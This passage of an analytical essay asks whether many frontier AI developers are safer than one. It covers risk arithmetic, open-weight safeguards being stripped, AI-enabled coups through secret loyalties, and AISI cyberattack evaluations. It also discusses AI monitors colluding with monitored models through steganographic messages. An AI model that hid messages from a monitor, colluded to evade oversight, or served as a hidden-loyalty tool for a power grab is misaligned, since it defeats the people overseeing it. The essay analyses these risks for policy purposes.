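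Rivals can reduce the risk if their systems can contain a failure elsewhere, for example by fixing security holes before a runaway agent exploits them. If each rival independently contains a failure with probability d, a developer's yearly risk of an uncontained failure is 0.02 × (1 − d)^(n−1). The table shows the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year:

| Assumption | One developer | Three | Ten |
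|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures, no defence | 2% | 5.9% | 18% |
| Three-quarters of each developer's risk is shared | 2% | 3.0% | 6.4% |
| Each rival contains 10% of failures | 2% | 4.8% | 7.5% |
| Each rival contains 30% of failures | 2% | 2.9% | 0.8% |

If each rival can contain 30% of failures, three developers are more dangerous than one, but ten are safer than either. The first few rivals add more failures than they contain, but this reverses as more join. A world with a few near-equal developers could therefore be more dangerous than one with a single leader or one with many rivals.

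This result requires defenders that do not share blind spots, have time to act, and are strong enough. A follower with a much shorter time horizon may be unable to contain the leader's model, in which case it adds its own risk and little protection. Ten developers with similar capabilities might make the world safer, but one leader and nine weak followers probably would not.

### The average, the best or the worst system

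Fogelson and colleagues ask whether safety depends on the average system, the best-aligned one or the worst when many developers have models close to the frontier. (An aligned system reliably pursues what people intend it to.) They think the answer depends on the threat. If a single misaligned frontier system is enough to cause a catastrophe, safety depends on the worst one, and the spread of frontier systems is alarming. If many aligned systems together can hold off a few bad ones, the average matters more, and the same spread may be protective.

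A simple calculation shows how far these measures can diverge. Give each developer a random safety score, uniformly distributed between 0 and 100. The expected average is 50 for any number of developers, but the expected worst score is 100/(n + 1) and the expected best is 100n/(n + 1):

| Developers | Worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| 10 | 9 | 50 | 91 |

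The risk of a deadly engineered virus depends on the least careful developer, because nine careful developers cannot undo a single release. The risk of fraud depends more on the average level of care, since each careless system adds some victims. For software flaws, the best system can sometimes protect everybody, because if a careful developer's model finds a flaw first, the fix helps every user who installs it, whichever model they use. But attackers and defenders may need different skills, so a model that is slightly better at finding flaws can help attackers more than defenders.

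The harm a misaligned system does depends on how powerful it is as well as how often it misbehaves. Fogelson and colleagues describe expected harm after t years as ε × r^t, where ε is the share of cases in which a model misbehaves and r is the factor by which the damage each case can do grows every year. If ε halves every year but r is 3, expected harm still rises 1.5-fold a year and is 7.6 times as high after five years. A slightly careless leader may therefore be more dangerous today than a very careless developer two years behind it, but in two years the more careless developer will have a model as powerful as the leader's is now.

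The least safe widely available system is likely to be an open-weight model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that such models are only a few months behind the leaders in ability but far behind in safety. Their developers cannot monitor users, close accounts or withdraw a model after release. According to AISI, anyone with the weights can often easily reverse the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

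### A leader without a counterweight

If one developer dominated, a government would have only one company to inspect, one set of model weights to protect from theft, and one management to persuade if it wanted a pause. With no close competitor, the company could also take longer over safety without losing its lead.

However, nobody would be able to stop that company if its own leaders became the threat. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could seize power using AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. Forethought's summary of the report names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage such a coup, and warns that it could happen even in an established democracy.

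The argument starts from a limit on today's rulers. As Davidson and colleagues point out, even dictators need other people, since soldiers have to fight and civil servants have to carry out orders. If enough of them refuse, a coup fails. AI could replace them, and the report identifies three ways in which this would make a coup easier:

- Institutional leaders could make a whole AI workforce loyal to themselves, so that no soldier or official is left who might refuse.
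- Somebody could give AI systems a secret loyalty that inspectors would struggle to detect.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the abilities that a coup requires.

Having more developers does most to reduce the risk from one group having exclusive access to advanced AI. If a near-peer reaches the same abilities two or three months later, a group inside the leading company has exclusive access for only those months, while the leaders of a dominant developer might have it for years. Having several suppliers also limits what a secret loyalty in one supplier's model can do, provided that an army or ministry uses more than one supplier and no supplier has trained its model on another's outputs.

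Having many developers offers much less protection against a head of state. A government that can give orders to every AI company in its territory could demand loyal systems from all of them, so having five developers in one country may protect people from any one company's executives but not from that government. Davidson and colleagues treat concentration of power within a leading project as a separate danger from concentration between projects. If three people at a company can use its strongest unreleased model without anyone checking their instructions, having rivals does not remove that risk.

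A dominant company could also gain a great deal of power without a coup. Fogelson and colleagues expect that in areas where ever-greater ability is valuable, the owners of the most compute will be able to set terms of use, block applications that hurt their interests and charge high prices.

Oversight of one company is simpler, but it may be weaker. If there is only one frontier developer, inspectors can't compare its accident rates, tests or justifications with those of another, and staff who object to its practices have nowhere comparable to go. METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic shows how much outsiders already depend on what a developer lets them publish. Anthropic's customers, recruits and investors can at least choose a competitor, which they could not do if it were the only frontier developer.

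### Conflict, collusion and failures without a culprit

With several developers, interactions between their systems can cause harm even when each system works as intended. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides these failures into three kinds. Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to work together, as when two driverless cars swerve in the same direction to avoid each other. Conflict happens when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, as when pricing agents keep prices high.

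Better alignment does not prevent conflict, because perfectly obedient military agents in two hostile countries would carry out those countries' hostile aims. Speed may make this worse, because the agents could exchange threats and escalate before any official has read the first message.

Many proposals for controlling powerful AI use one model to monitor another, which fails if the two collude. Hammond and colleagues discuss one way models could do this, steganography, in which agents hide messages inside ordinary-looking text. Using a different developer's model as the monitor might make collusion less likely, which is a small advantage of having several developers.

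Hammond and colleagues also warn that developers test their systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact in use. Three developers' models make three possible pairs, and ten developers' models make 45, not counting larger groups or different versions. Errors that are harmless in a single system can build up across a network. The resulting damage may not be any single developer's responsibility, and courts would then have to decide who is liable.

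But many of these risks depend on the number of agents rather than the number of companies. A developer can run millions of copies of one model for customers with opposing interests, and those copies can compete, collude or misunderstand each other. A monopoly could more easily set common rules for all of them, but its copies might also collude more easily, since they would share the same habits and blind spots.

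*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) goes further and describes ways AI could lead to human extinction without any one person or system being the cause. The danger in these stories comes from what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, such as a war or an economy, which continues in much the same way whichever agents carry out its parts. For example, if one company leaves a profitable market for reasons of conscience, another usually takes its place.

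In one of the stories, automated companies form a "production web", trading with each other until they gradually stop needing anything from companies outside it. Competition rewards the most efficient producers, so a company that slows down to keep humans involved loses business to one that does not.

Critch's scenario does not explain well why companies with aligned AI would let this happen. A company whose AI truly served its shareholders could be just as automated and efficient, and would not use its resources in ways that harmed them. This objection is weaker for people who aren't shareholders. A factory can serve its owners while polluting other people's water, and if every competitor does the same, one clean factory will not save the river. The scenario therefore requires both competition between companies and governments that fail to regulate such harms. It is a reason to doubt that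 aligned developers alone are enough for safety, but it does not show that several developers are more dangerous than one.

### Dangerous abilities that need only a fixed horizon

If a dangerous ability requires only a fixed time horizon, developers with small budgets will eventually be able to afford it. If compute per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year and better methods cut the compute needed 3.5-fold a year, the cost of any given ability falls by a factor of 4.9 a year. An ability that first takes a $1 billion training run would then cost $10 million after just under three years and $1 million after about four years and four months. Distillation could lower the cost sooner.

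Export controls and other limits on compute delay this spread but do not stop it. If controls cut a developer's compute by a factor of k, and its effective compute grows by a factor of g a year, they delay it by

ln(k) / ln(g) years

The table assumes that the developer still learns every shared method and gets better chips over time, only fewer of them:

| Compute left after controls | Delay with a constant budget | Delay with a budget that triples every year |
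|---|---|---|
| Half | 5 months | 3 months |
| A tenth | 17 months | 10 months |
| A hundredth | 35 months | 21 months |

If methods improve only 2-fold a year, the bottom of Whitfill and colleagues' range, a tenfold cut would hold back a developer with a constant budget for 27 months instead of 17. Controls that also kept the developer from getting better chips would lengthen the delay, if they worked. In July, the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

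For abilities where more is always better, the same controls can maintain a lasting gap. Examples from Fogelson and colleagues include the number of targets an attacker can hit, the speed of an attack and the ability to adapt to active defenders. A country could therefore keep its lead in large-scale cyber operations long after small groups had learned to break into a badly protected company.

Results on AISI's simulated 20-hour network attack show the same ability spreading to more developers. When CAISI (2026) and AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on it in July, the model completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. It averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, two of which finished the attack in six and seven attempts out of ten. But an attacker may need only one success. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, 22 independent attempts give a 90% chance of at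 least one success. Those attempts would cost about $1,000 at the $46 per attempt that AISI estimated for another Chinese model, GLM-5.2.

A real network would be harder to break into than the simulation, which has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberately built-in path to the goal. Repeated attempts on a real company would also give its staff more chances to notice. Still, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

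How much a delay helps depends on what defenders do with it. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before others get the same abilities without safeguards. Companies can install many software fixes within a few months. Each fix also makes attacks harder, so a horizon long enough for last year's attack may no longer be enough. Hospitals and vaccine makers need much longer to prepare for a new virus, so a delay of four to seven months would help them less.

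### What Moonshot's restraint achieved

The maker of an open-weight model can still limit its abilities before release. Moonshot removed cyberattack-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out in October 2026, because it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do. Constantin gives the results on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

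| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but left most of the new hacking ability in place. Without them, the model would have scored 57 points higher than Kimi K3, and the cuts removed about a sixth of that gain. Much of a model's hacking ability probably comes from its general skill with code, which Moonshot did not want to remove.

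AISI's later tests gave similar results. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new simulated networks that were more secure than the earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI concludes that open models remain about as far behind closed ones as before, but that the models anyone can download have become more capable at cyber tasks.

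Anyone who wants the strongest freely available model for hacking can also choose DeepSeek's, which scored higher than the released Kimi. When the level of risk depends on the most dangerous available system, one developer's restraint helps only if the others match it. Two or three open-weight developers near the frontier might agree to do so after a few conversations, but if there were thirty, at least one would probably refuse.

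Removing material from training can be harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse. An attacker can often strip out refusals, but to restore a skill the model never learned, they would have to find or create the missing training material. The leaders' precautions may also help. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's filters leave rivals few offensive answers to distil. A few careful leaders could therefore slow the spread of a dangerous skill to many followers, as long as the followers depend on them.

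### Agreements with missing signatories

An agreement becomes harder to keep as more parties have to honour it. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of keeping to a secret limit, the chance that all of them do is 73% with three developers and 35% with ten. Inspectors can raise those odds, but they need access to every developer that matters, including any that never signed the agreement.

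The most recent attempt is the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the Élysée, the French president's office, published on 9 November. It states that no single state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks. Its signatories promise to work towards a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publish non-sensitive findings and to share warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promise to disclose their models' known risks and to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

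*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies as signatories. The Dutch government's version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine of each, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitting the Japanese company Sakana AI. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral appear on both lists. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google, Meta or any Chinese developer, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

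Two of the three companies with the strongest public models have therefore signed the Paris Call. Google, the third, has not, and neither have the Chinese developers of the best open-weight models. The Call sets no limit on capabilities and no deadlines, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it lacks force. The absence of Google and the Chinese developers would severely weaken a limit on capabilities. The signatories would slow down while those companies caught up or moved ahead, and a dangerous ability would still spread through the non-signatories' models.

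Incomplete membership does less harm to the measures the declaration actually contains. A warning from OpenAI about a new kind of failure is useful to Anthropic whether or not Google has signed, and each additional member adds more warnings. Shared test methods are also useful without full membership, because an evaluator can apply them to any model it can download or rent. The weak wording may have been necessary to get rivals to sign at all, but it also means nobody can yet tell whether a signatory has broken its promise.

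Another gap concerns models with open weights. Developers promise to build ways of shutting down model operations "within their control", which cannot include copies on other people's machines. The declaration acknowledges that users can remove safeguards from open-weight models and calls for developers to address this risk while preserving the benefits of openness, but it does not explain how.

With one dominant developer, a government could write the rules into a licence, if it were still strong enough to enforce them. With three to five near-peers, inspectors could visit each one, and rivals would have the skill and motive to report suspicious progress. With hundreds of capable developers, no agreement could include every one. Fogelson and colleagues expect that regulators would then need either the cooperation of many actors or controls on the hardware itself, which would take new technology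 and a great deal of political will. Controls on new chips would not stop people from running weights they have already downloaded on chips they already own.
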